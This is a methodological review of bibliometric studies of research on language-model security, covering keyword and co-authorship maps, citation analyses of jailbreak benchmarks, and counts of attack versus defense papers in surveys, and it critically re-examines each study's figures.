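Singh and Gupta (2026) profile the peer-reviewed literature in more detail in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for English-language articles and conference papers from 2021 to 2025. A paper had to mention language models and at least one attack term, such as "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "data leakage" or "membership inference" (working out whether a record was in a model's training data). It also had to contain "security", "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities", which would exclude a jailbreak paper that referred only to safety or alignment. The search returned 475 records, and removing duplicates left 410. Singh and Gupta didn't screen these by hand, so some may mention the subject only in passing.

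They report an average annual growth rate of 114.07%, meaning that output slightly more than doubled each year. The usual formula is

annual growth = (papers in last year ÷ papers in first year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

although the version they print has the fraction upside down. Only the first and last years affect the result, and both are weak here. No paper from 2021 qualified and few from 2022 did, while a small number carry a 2026 date because the databases indexed them before formal publication. An increase from 1 paper in 2022 to 21 in 2026 would give exactly 114.07%, so the published rate may well depend on a single early paper and an incomplete final year. The field clearly grew fast, but the decimal places mean nothing.

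The 410 papers have 1,493 authors and come from 103 journals and proceedings series. The largest source, with 34 papers, is Lecture Notes in Computer Science, which publishes the proceedings of many conferences. ACL's annual meeting has 24, and NeurIPS, AAAI and the journal IEEE Access have 10 each. ICLR, ICML and the four main security conferences are not among the eight leading sources that Singh and Gupta list. The count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers includes 286 on red-teaming alone, so this set is evidently a small and rather unrepresentative part of the literature.

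The most-cited paper in the set is by Wei and colleagues (2023), on why safety training fails, with 313 citations. Next are the papers by Greshake and colleagues (2023) on prompt injection, with 187, Carlini and colleagues (2023) on text attacks against chatbots, with 113, and Qi and colleagues (2024), with 87. The 410 papers average 4.093 citations each, or about 1,680 in total, so these four received more than 40% of all the citations. The other 406 average about 2.4 each, but most of the papers had little time to be cited, with an average age of about four months.

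Singh and Gupta used only Scopus and Web of Science, which excluded work that exists only on arXiv. Their ranking omits Zou and colleagues' GCG paper, one of the best-known attack papers, even though they cite it in their introduction. A reader who relied on the ranking would get a distorted idea of which attacks mattered.

The merged records also contained no reference lists, so Singh and Gupta based their maps on keywords. They couldn't draw a co-citation map, which links two papers if later papers cite both, or a historiographic map, which traces who cited whom over time. They could report that the paper by Greshake and colleagues had 187 citations, but not how many came from the other 409 papers. They also couldn't tell whether research on jailbreaks and research on data leakage build on the same earlier work.

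### Maps of keywords

To make a keyword map, a researcher collects the keywords from every paper, merges variants such as "LLM" and "large language models", and counts how many papers contain each pair of keywords. Software then draws a dot for each keyword, draws lines between keywords that occur together, and groups closely connected dots into clusters.

Very common keywords would link to almost everything, so many programs correct for how often each keyword occurs. Suppose that of 400 papers, 100 use the keyword "jailbreak" and 40 use "red teaming". If the two were unrelated, about 10 papers would have both (100 × 40 ÷ 400). If 30 papers have both, the pair occurs three times as often as expected by chance, and the program will place the two keywords close together.

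Singh and Gupta's set has 771 author keywords. In their map, "large language model" is in the center, with strong links to "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "adversarial attack" and "AI safety". Another cluster contains privacy terms, such as "data leakage" and "differential privacy", which have many links among themselves but few to the cluster on prompt attacks. A third contains general computer security terms, and a smaller group covers language processing. Singh and Gupta conclude that research on privacy and research on prompt attacks have developed separately and that researchers should bring them together.

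Some of this separation probably comes from the search. Singh and Gupta searched for prompt attacks and privacy attacks by name, and a paper needed only one such term to qualify, so two clusters were likely from the start. The map doesn't show whether the two groups of researchers read each other's papers, because authors can cite work with different keywords from their own.

Singh and Gupta also mapped the topics by centrality, which is how strongly a topic is linked to other topics, and density, which is how strongly its own keywords are linked to one another. Computer security scored high on both, while privacy had high density but low centrality. Prompt injection scored low on both, which placed it among the "emerging or declining" topics. This kind of map doesn't distinguish emerging topics from declining ones, but prompt injection is hardly declining, since almost as many titles on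 Waseda's August 2026 list contain that term as contain "jailbreak".

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) mapped a wider field to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about the risk of human extinction. In November 2023 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following references to and from 11 influential works. After reading the candidates, they kept 383 that gave the need for safe AI as a motive and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

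Their map uses words from titles and abstracts instead of keywords. The program VOSviewer counted each term once per paper and ignored terms that occurred fewer than ten times. It grouped the rest into four clusters. The largest concerns people and society, including trust and accountability. Another covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and must avoid dangerous actions as it learns. A third covers classification and its reliability with noisy data. The fourth covers adversarial attacks and defenses.

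Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take the separate cluster as a sign of the subject's importance, but it reflects a distinctive vocabulary at least as much, because abstracts about attacks use words that other abstracts seldom contain. When they sorted the papers by the type of risk addressed, adversarial attacks were only the sixth largest of eight categories, well behind noise and outliers.

The search behind the map took place about three months after the GCG paper appeared, and most of the work it covered was peer-reviewed, so it could have included very little research on jailbreaks. The map shows where work on fooling image classifiers and similar systems stood within AI safety before much of the field turned to chatbots. A new search might place robustness quite differently.

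### Maps of co-authors

A co-authorship map has a dot for each researcher and a line between any two who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used one to measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

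Most of these people had written only one paper in the set. Roytburg and Miller left them out to keep the network from becoming too sparse, so the final map shows 4,564 authors with at least two papers each. They used keywords in the papers to label 1,233 of these authors as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics, and the other 2,328 as mixed.

The reported share of links that join authors of the same category is 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for links involving safety researchers, and 68.2% for links involving ethics researchers. The last two figures are presumably lower because the calculations differ in how they treat mixed authors, who are about half of the network.

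Other results suggest a more modest divide. Roytburg and Miller measured how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

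They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they consider a fragile dependence on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network and would exist without the divide.

Roytburg and Miller's map places jailbreak research on the safety side because their safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection", "red teaming" and "AI robustness". The map can therefore show that researchers on these topics seldom write with ethics researchers, but not how close they are to other safety researchers. It also misses most connections with computer security, because its twelve conferences include SaTML, a small conference on secure machine learning, but none of the four main security conferences.

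Silva and Oduro drew the boundary of AI safety differently. Their data included 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, but their model classed only 27.3% of these as safety. It put 31.0% under reliability, which includes the robustness of image models, and 32.1% under general machine learning. A paper on protecting an image classifier can therefore be central to AI safety on one map and outside it on another.

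Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations because they considered them a noisy sign of how researchers received a work. Coauthorship is better evidence that two people engaged with each other's ideas, but it misses most use of research, which happens between strangers. One team can run another's attack as a baseline for years, or discover that it doesn't work, without the two ever writing a paper together.

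## Statistical studies of which papers are cited

Citations record some of the use researchers make of work by people they don't know, and with enough papers it is possible to test which features are associated with higher citation counts. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). It found that benchmarks by prominent authors had more citations, but found no such advantage for tidier code. The other large studies cover AI safety as a whole and compare companies, universities and countries.

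### Benchmarks against other papers

Chu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for benchmark papers released between November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and November 1, 2024. They checked 39 candidates by hand and kept 31: 12 on jailbreaks, 13 on hallucination and 6 on prompt injection. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics, 246 of them on jailbreaks, from four curated lists on GitHub. They used these lists because a search on hallucination alone returned about 37,100 papers, most of which mentioned it only as background.

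All 31 benchmarks were also on these lists, so both groups leave out papers that no list maintainer noticed. Chu and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because including more obscure papers, which would have fewer citations, would make the benchmarks look more influential. They are probably right, but the results describe only the more visible papers in the field.

Their main measure was citation density (citations per day since release), without self-citations. They compared the two groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the papers together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because it uses only ranks, it suits skewed data. They measured the size of any difference with Cliff's delta:

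δ = (pairs in which the benchmark has more − pairs in which the other paper has more) ÷ all pairs

The 31 benchmarks tended to have higher citation density than the 382 other papers (δ = 0.112). If there were no ties, a randomly chosen benchmark would have a higher density than a randomly chosen other paper about 56% of the time. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't differ, was 0.309, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

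The means show the opposite pattern, with 30.6 citations for benchmarks and 47.8 for the other papers, presumably because a few famous papers raised the second figure. Either way, the difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

A moderate advantage for benchmarks is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for δ runs from 0.310 in their favor to 0.090 against them, and Chu and colleagues set the boundary of a medium effect at 0.33. They nevertheless conclude that any real difference must be small, because their test had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Benchmarks did have more GitHub stars (δ = 0.347, p = 0.004), which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

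These results combine the three topics. Jailbreak benchmarks had a higher average citation density than other jailbreak papers, while hallucination benchmarks had a lower average than other hallucination papers. Chu and colleagues didn't test the topics separately because they considered 25 papers the minimum for each group.

### Running the benchmarks' code

To test whether the code worked, two doctoral researchers independently followed each repository's instructions on a server with four high-end graphics processors. If a repository still didn't run after four hours of work, they marked it as not runnable. When their results differed, the study used the more favorable one. The whole process took over 220 hours.

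Converted to counts, the reported percentages give 21 benchmarks with code that ran, 3 with code that didn't, and 7 with no public code. Only 12 ran without modification, which is 39% of all 31 benchmarks and half of the 24 with public code. Chu and colleagues describe the remaining 61% as repositories that need modification, but that figure includes the seven with no public code. The usual problems were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that didn't exist on other computers.

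Repairs to code can make results harder to compare. Of the 27 public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0, and six of those had code that didn't reliably match any stated version. The two researchers both got the failing code running, one by rewriting the commands and the other by building a workaround that kept the old ones. Two later papers that cite the same benchmark may likewise report results from slightly different tests, and readers couldn't tell from the citations or, in many cases, from the papers themselves.

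Only two of the 31 benchmarks had ethical guidance in their repositories. Chu and colleagues looked closely at JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark with a public archive of attack results. The archive held 1,803 responses from four models, of which 940 (52%) were labeled as successful jailbreaks. The responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles in plain text, and neither the archive nor the main repository had a warning about their use. The benchmark's paper discusses the ethical issues, but someone who goes straight to the files won't see that discussion. Publishing the files lets other researchers check the original scoring, which they could still do if the files carried a warning.

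### Which benchmarks had more citations

Chu and colleagues then looked for features that went with higher citation density among the 31 benchmarks.

| Feature of the benchmark | Relation to citation density |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among its authors | Strong positive correlation (0.71) |
| Runnable code, compared with no accessible code | Higher density (p = 0.004) |
| Code that runs unmodified, compared with no accessible code | Higher density (p = 0.005) |
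| Availability of code and data | Not significant (p = 0.058) |
| Publication status | Not significant (p = 0.072) |
| Authors' part of the world | Not significant (p = 0.152) |
| Industry involvement | Not significant (p = 0.834) |
| Code quality and maintenance | No significant correlation on any measure |

Chu and colleagues write that the community rewards code that works, but the significant difference they found was between papers with runnable code and papers with no accessible code, which appear to be groups of 21 and 7. Their comparison of working code with broken code is a better test of the claim. It showed no significant difference, but only three papers had broken code. They also found no significant difference between code that ran immediately and code that needed repairs.

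Releasing code could attract citations by making a benchmark easier to use, but teams that release code may also be better funded or keener to promote their work. Popularity could also lead to better code, because users of a popular repository report bugs and give its authors a reason to fix them. Topic may matter as well. The percentages imply that four of the seven papers without code were about hallucination and none were about prompt injection, and the test did not adjust for topic.

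Some support comes from machine learning in general. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) used records of attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers independently. Papers that other people could reproduce had higher citation rates, and so did papers whose authors released code. Many of these papers were chosen out of personal interest, so they aren't a fair sample of the field, and the results aren't specific to jailbreak research.

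Raff also shows that such results can be fragile. An earlier study of psychology, economics and social science had concluded that papers received more citations if they failed to replicate. Raff reanalyzed its data with a simple model and found no relationship using Google Scholar's citation counts but a strong positive one using Semantic Scholar's, although the two sets of counts agreed closely. Much of the problem came from pooling fields with different citation rates. A model that treated the fields separately and followed citations year by year showed no relationship in any of the three. Chu and colleagues also pool different topics, and their 31 benchmarks are far too few for such a model.

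Chu and colleagues measured code quality with automatic tools that check such things as programming errors, style and complexity, and with records of how often the code was updated. A benchmark could score highly on all of these and still have badly chosen requests or a judge that mistakes refusals for successes. The results suggest that researchers don't choose benchmarks for their code quality, but they don't show whether researchers choose the ones that measure jailbreaks best.

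Finding no significant relationship among 31 papers is also weak evidence that none exists. Publication status had three categories: leading conferences, other conferences, and workshops or preprints. Some of these groups must have been small, and a p-value of 0.072 is close enough to the threshold that a larger study could easily find a difference. Chu and colleagues checked whether they had enough papers to compare the 31 benchmark papers with the other 382, but not to compare the 31 with each other. Their strict correction for running many tests reduces false positives but, as they acknowledge, makes real relationships easier to miss.

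### The h-index correlation

A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. For each benchmark, Chu and colleagues took the highest h-index among its authors. They compared it with citation density using Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw numbers. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

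where n is the number of papers. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they have no consistent relationship, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.71 is high for this kind of research. With only 31 papers it is also imprecise, and a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.47 to 0.85. Even the low end would be a moderate correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

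However, the highest h-index on a team partly reflects the team's size, because a team of 20 has more chances than a team of three to include someone with a very high h-index. Larger teams might also collect more citations because more people promote the paper.

Another difficulty is that Chu and colleagues took the h-index from Semantic Scholar and don't appear to have reconstructed what it was when each benchmark came out. A benchmark's success could therefore be a cause of its authors' prominence rather than a result of it. The direct effect must be small, because one paper can raise an h-index by at most one, which hardly matters for a professor who already has 60. The indirect effect could be larger for a junior team if the benchmark led people to cite their other papers. Using each author's h-index on the day of release would remove this problem.

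Chu and colleagues also tried to separate the eight factors with a regression on only 31 papers, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The coefficient for the highest h-index was strongly positive, but the one for the highest total citation count was strongly negative, although both are meant to measure prominence. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between the two measures and the small sample, and don't base any conclusions on the regression.

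### The Matthew effect and better work

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, which MIT News summarizes as the possibility that work by high-status people gets more attention than equivalent work by less well-known people. This could happen in jailbreak research without any bad intent. A student who needs a benchmark and finds six may choose the one by a researcher whose name they recognize, because reading all six papers carefully would take a week.

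The rival explanation is that prominent authors do better work. They may have more experience, stronger collaborators and more computing power, and may be better at seeing which test the field needs. Both explanations predict a correlation between prominence and citations, so the correlation of 0.71 is not evidence for one over the other. Chu and colleagues name both and say they can't separate them with their data. They found no correlation between prominence and code quality, but this is weak evidence against the rival explanation, since researchers don't become prominent by writing good code.

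One way to separate the effect of an author's status from that of a paper's quality is to find a case where the author's status changes but the paper stays the same. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) did this with biomedical scientists who became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment. They compared later citations to articles the scientists had published before the appointment with citations to closely matched articles. Citations rose after the appointment, but the increase was small and brief. It was larger when an article's quality was more uncertain and when the scientist had relatively low status beforehand.

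*Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013) followed the careers of 450 highly cited scientists and found that an author's reputation was the main influence on a paper's yearly citation rate until the paper reached a certain number of citations. After that, reputation had a negligible effect.

A new jailbreak benchmark has few citations, and its quality is hard to judge because the field disagrees about how to score attacks, so the Matthew effect should be relatively strong for these papers if the findings from established sciences carry over. But Azoulay and colleagues found only a small effect, which makes it doubtful that status alone could produce a correlation of 0.71. Most likely, prominent authors make benchmarks that are somewhat better or more useful on average, and their names bring additional attention. How much each factor contributes is unknown.

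Reputation may affect citations through conference acceptance as well as through readers' choices. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) modeled acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference, holding constant the average reviewer score and whether the paper came from a top-ten institution. A last author (usually the senior member of the team) with about average reputation gave a paper an advantage equivalent to 0.16 points of reviewer score, and one near the top of the reputation scale gave an advantage of 0.29 points.

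A benchmark can also benefit from its own early success, whoever wrote it. In a simple model known as preferential attachment, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has:

chance of next citation = paper's citations ÷ citations of all competing papers

In one model of citation, papers gain new citations in proportion to the number they already have. If two benchmarks have 30 and 10 citations, the first has a 75% chance of getting the next citation that goes to either. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) cites earlier work in which a model of this type fit real citations well. An early benchmark or baseline attack could therefore stay ahead for years even if no one is impressed by its authors.

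Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 people with experience in language-model safety, and most agreed that an author's prominence affects how visible or influential a paper or its repository becomes. Four added that blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic can make a large difference. Twenty said that higher code quality made them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it didn't affect their decision. Those 20 answers don't match the citation data well, perhaps because people think of "quality" as code that runs, or because they describe what they would like to do rather than what they do.

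### Companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examine the link between citations and well-known labs in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities.

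Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations. For generative AI in general, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. OpenAI averaged 278, Anthropic 131 and Google DeepMind 72. But Microsoft averaged only 32, close to the University of Washington's 30, so the advantage belongs to certain companies rather than to industry as a whole. This may be why Chu and colleagues, who recorded only whether any company took part, found no association between industry involvement and citations.

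The data are biased toward the companies in one respect. OpenAlex, the main source, contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. A company can choose to feature its best work on its website, whereas OpenAlex would include every minor paper from a university. The keywords included "transformer", which could also pick up university papers on electrical equipment. The citation counts came from Google Scholar, which avoids some of OpenAlex's matching errors.

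However, the dataset omits about 13,000 citations to a 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions. These would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. A single paper can therefore change the company's average substantially.

None of these figures are specifically for jailbreak papers. The companies' lead in safety citations comes mostly from papers on alignment training and model testing. Adversarial attacks belong to a separate category, privacy and security, although some jailbreak papers were probably classified as testing. The alignment papers also describe methods used to build popular chatbots, which gives researchers reasons to cite them that don't apply to an attack or a defense. Jailbreak papers from large companies may well have a citation advantage, but these data can't show its size.

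### AI safety compared with the rest of AI

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts citations to AI safety research worldwide. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it reported that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, the figures for 2017 to 2022 were 33 and 16. The gap may have shrunk because of a surge of safety articles in 2023 that had had little time to be cited.

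According to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the newest data cover 2019 to 2024 and add a category for adversarial machine learning. The table gives average citations per article for seven countries.

| Country | All AI | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.9 | 48.1 | 43.3 | 66% |
| China | 22.3 | 35.5 | 25.9 | 365% |
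| United Kingdom | 34.2 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 119% |
| Germany | 27.1 | 32.3 | 30.6 | 139% |
| Canada | 30.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 137% |
| India | 11.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 1,481% |
| Japan | 13.9 | 26.9 | 20.7 | 130% |

Safety articles averaged more citations than AI articles in each of these countries, by 11% in the United Kingdom and by almost 100% in Japan. The Observatory deliberately defines safety broadly, including explainability, bias and general reliability as well as adversarial inputs. A classifier identifies the articles, and the Observatory treats the results as estimates.

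Part of safety's citation advantage may come from which organizations write about it. Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Baidu all averaged fewer citations for their safety articles than for their AI articles in general, while Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba averaged more. If other leading organizations also averaged fewer for safety, the field's high average would come mainly from their writing a larger share of its articles. The gap between companies and universities is also much smaller in this data than in Strauss and colleagues' data. Meta's safety articles averaged 70.5 citations and Stanford's 71.1. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't among the ten companies listed.

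Comparisons between countries depend heavily on the age of the articles. Safety research grew much faster in China than in the United States, so China's articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. The Observatory's list of top-cited articles avoids this problem by taking the top 10% from each year separately. About 13.9% of US safety articles and 13.5% of Chinese ones are on that list, but the top US articles average 235.3 citations and the top Chinese articles 171.8. Most of the gap between the two countries' overall averages comes from these top articles. An article with authors in both countries counts for each.

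Adversarial machine learning is the Observatory's closest category to jailbreak research. China produced 27% of the articles in this category and the United States 18%, whereas the United States produced 21% of all safety articles and China 12%. US articles again averaged more citations, but they are also older on average, since the number of US articles fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024 while China's roughly doubled.

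The shares imply about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning in six years, more than twice as many as Carlini's list contained when updates to it stopped. The category must therefore cover much more than attacks and defenses, and may include generative adversarial networks. Nvidia, well known for its work on those networks, averages 238.9 citations per article on 32 articles in the category, compared with Microsoft's 83.5 on 140.

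## What surveys cite: attacks, defenses and the venues they come from

Survey authors read more of a field than most researchers do, so their reference lists show which papers specialists consider worth knowing about. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, used such lists to argue that AI security has too little work on defenses compared with attacks. Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers in the references of 16 systematization of knowledge papers (SoKs), or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. Most of the SoKs cite more attack papers than defense papers, but the size of the imbalance depends heavily on the choice of SoKs, and only one of the 16 is about jailbreaks.

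### How Zhang labeled the papers

The SoKs were published at security conferences from 2018 to 2025, except for two that IEEE S&P had accepted but not yet published. Their subjects range from speech recognition to model theft. Zhang sorted the cited papers by hand, using each paper's title and the SoK's description of it, and checked the abstract when in doubt. A paper counted as an attack if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defense if it mainly prevented, detected or reduced such exploitation. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers without a dominant contribution.

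To count each paper once, Zhang matched titles, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. A paper whose title changed between preprint and publication could still count twice.

Giving each paper one label is a simplification. Hong and colleagues gave papers several labels in their SoK because a single dominant label hides combinations. Zhang doesn't report whether a second person labeled the same papers, so the error rate is unknown. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, tools that help people avoid facial recognition count as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but the people using them would probably call them defenses.

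The 16 reference lists contained 787 attack entries and 563 defense entries before Zhang removed duplicates. Removing duplicates cut the attack entries by 18% and the defense entries by 8%, so attack papers were more likely to appear in several SoKs. Perhaps many SoKs cite the same famous attacks, and there is no comparable set of defenses. The choice of SoKs could also explain the difference, since two of the 16 cover almost the same subject, the reconstruction of private training data in federated learning (in which many devices train one model without pooling their data). Together, those two have 90 attack entries and 42 defense entries.

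### How much one SoK changes the total

Two SoKs strongly affect the totals. An SoK on black-box attacks, which need access only to a model's inputs and outputs, cites 5 defenses and 172 attacks, which make up 22% of all attack entries. An SoK on certified robustness, which covers defenses with a mathematical proof that small changes to an input can't alter the model's answer, cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, which make up 29% of all defense entries. The table recalculates the ratio from Zhang's figures under different choices.

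| Papers counted | Attack | Defense | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box attacks SoK | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified-robustness SoK | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of these | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| Facial-recognition SoK's labels reversed | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

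The last four rows include duplicates. Every row has more attacks than defenses, by 10% to 92%. The median SoK cites about 1.8 attacks per defense.

Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defenses, but the figures in the paper's appendix give 12. The difference matters a little because there are so few SoKs. If each were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 5 about 21%. Two of the 12 cite only slightly more attacks than defenses (28 to 26 and 30 to 26), so labeling a few of the cited papers differently could reverse them.

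Zhang points out that the five most attack-heavy SoKs each cover one class of attack or evasion. The defense-heavy ones tend to cover a particular kind of defense. This follows almost by definition, since an SoK on black-box attacks has little reason to cite many defenses. Citation totals across SoKs therefore partly reflect how many of them are about attacks.

### The further surveys

Zhang also counted papers in further surveys. The text gives the number of these surveys as 21, but the appendix lists 24. Of the 24, 21 have a count of attack papers, 19 have a count of defense papers, and 16 have both. Zhang calculated a ratio for 15 of them and reports a mean of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper.

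That mean exaggerates the imbalance, because a ratio can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. Suppose one survey cites 50 attacks and 10 defenses, and another cites 10 attacks and 50 defenses. Together they cite 60 of each, but their ratios, 5 and 0.2, average 2.6. Dividing the mean number of attacks in Zhang's surveys (41.81) by the mean number of defenses (29.32) gives about 1.43. The two means cover slightly different sets of surveys, but the 16 surveys with both counts cite a total of 641 attacks and 442 defenses, or 1.45 attacks per defense.

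The survey without a ratio covers machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) and cites 14 attacks and 68 defenses. Including it also lowers the mean ratio, to 2.03. The median stays at about 1.8, the same as for the SoKs.

### Surveys of language models

Five of the reviews in Zhang's data deal mainly with jailbreaks or safeguards for language models. One is an SoK by Wang and colleagues on jailbreak guardrails, the filters and checks placed around a model. The others are surveys by Yi, Dong, Knowlton and Hakim, each with colleagues.

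| Review | Attack | Defense | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 35 | 58 | 0.60 |
| Yi and colleagues (2024) | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Dong and colleagues (2025) | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Knowlton and colleagues (2026) | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Hakim and colleagues (2026) | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

The four surveys together cite 156 attacks and 86 defenses (1.81 to 1), and adding the guardrail SoK lowers the ratio to 1.33 to 1 (191 attacks and 144 defenses). These totals probably count the best-known papers several times. The surveys by Knowlton and Hakim both appeared in 2026 and both have titles that mention jailbreak attacks and defenses, yet their ratios differ more than sixfold. The state of the field can hardly explain that, so most of the difference must come from how Knowlton and Hakim chose papers or how Zhang counted them.

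Like most of Zhang's, other reviews of jailbreaks cover more attacks than defenses. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compare 34 attacks with 20 defenses and conclude that defensive work lags far behind. But they describe the attacks they compare as representative, so their selection is weak evidence of how many studies exist.

*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey that began with keyword searches, covers 390 technical papers on large models, of which 60% are about attacks and 40% about defenses. Its outline lists 25 jailbreak attacks and 12 jailbreak defenses for language models. For diffusion models, which generate images, it lists 12 jailbreak attacks and 25 defenses, most of which are meant to make the model forget a concept. Attacks therefore do not always outnumber defenses in research on jailbreaks. Defenses may be more numerous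 for diffusion models because the problem of forgetting a concept suits the methods of machine-learning researchers.

### Security and machine-learning venues

Zhang also recorded where the papers cited by the 16 SoKs appeared. Security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers (2.10 to 1), while AI venues published 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers (1.12 to 1). If these figures count each paper once, as the overall totals do, security venues account for 99 of the 126 papers by which attacks outnumber defenses.

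| Venue | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

The AI total combines fields that differ sharply. In computer vision, attacks outnumbered defenses by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV. Zhang attributes this to the long history of adversarial examples in vision, where many defenses did not gain lasting trust.

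All four main security conferences lean toward attacks, and Zhang infers that security research has a general norm of favoring them. This is plausible, but it needs evidence on submissions. If security researchers submit three attack papers for every defense paper, a conference that accepts both at the same rate will publish about three times as many attack papers. The SoK also cites only a selection of the published papers, and that selection may favor attacks.

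The two unusual SoKs could also explain the gap between security and machine learning. Work on certified robustness appears largely at machine-learning conferences. If two-thirds of the 162 defenses in the certified-robustness SoK came from AI venues and no other SoK cited them, removing them would leave 189 defenses at those venues against roughly 330 attacks. That is about 1.75 attacks per defense, which would bring the AI venues much closer to the security ones. The SoK on black-box attacks may also have produced much of the imbalance at the vision conferences. Recalculating the venue figures without each SoK in turn would show whether either has this effect, and Zhang has made the data public.

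In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers described earlier, papers on red-teaming outnumbered those on safeguards, which suggests that these conferences may not favor defenses. But an even larger category, adversarial robustness, includes both attacks and defenses, so the count can't confirm or refute Zhang's ratios.

### The trend over time

In Zhang's data, attack and defense papers appeared in similarly small numbers until about 2015, after which attack papers outnumbered defense papers. The gap widened from 2017 to 2022, with the largest difference in 2021, and narrowed afterward.

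Zhang warns against reading the narrowing gap as a recovery in defense research, because SoKs take time to publish and so miss recent work. Only five of the 16 SoKs are from 2025, so nearly all the 2024 papers in the data must come from the reference lists of those five. One of them is the guardrail SoK, which leans toward defenses and covers a subject that barely existed before ChatGPT. Its references alone could narrow the gap in the final years.

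The earlier widening may also reflect the field's growth, since the difference between two counts grows with their size even if their ratio doesn't change. For example, a year with 20 attacks and 16 defenses has a gap of 4, and a year with 100 and 80 has a gap of 20, but both have 1.25 attacks per defense. Zhang's argument that the imbalance worsened as the field matured would be stronger with yearly ratios.

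### Why reference lists don't measure a field's output

Zhang acknowledges that survey references show how authors represent a field rather than how much research it produces. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* puts the number of papers on language-model security above 10,000. Hakim and colleagues' survey contributes 49 papers to Zhang's counts, less than 0.5% of that number. A random sample that small could still represent the field accurately, but survey authors choose papers for relevance, quality and fame.

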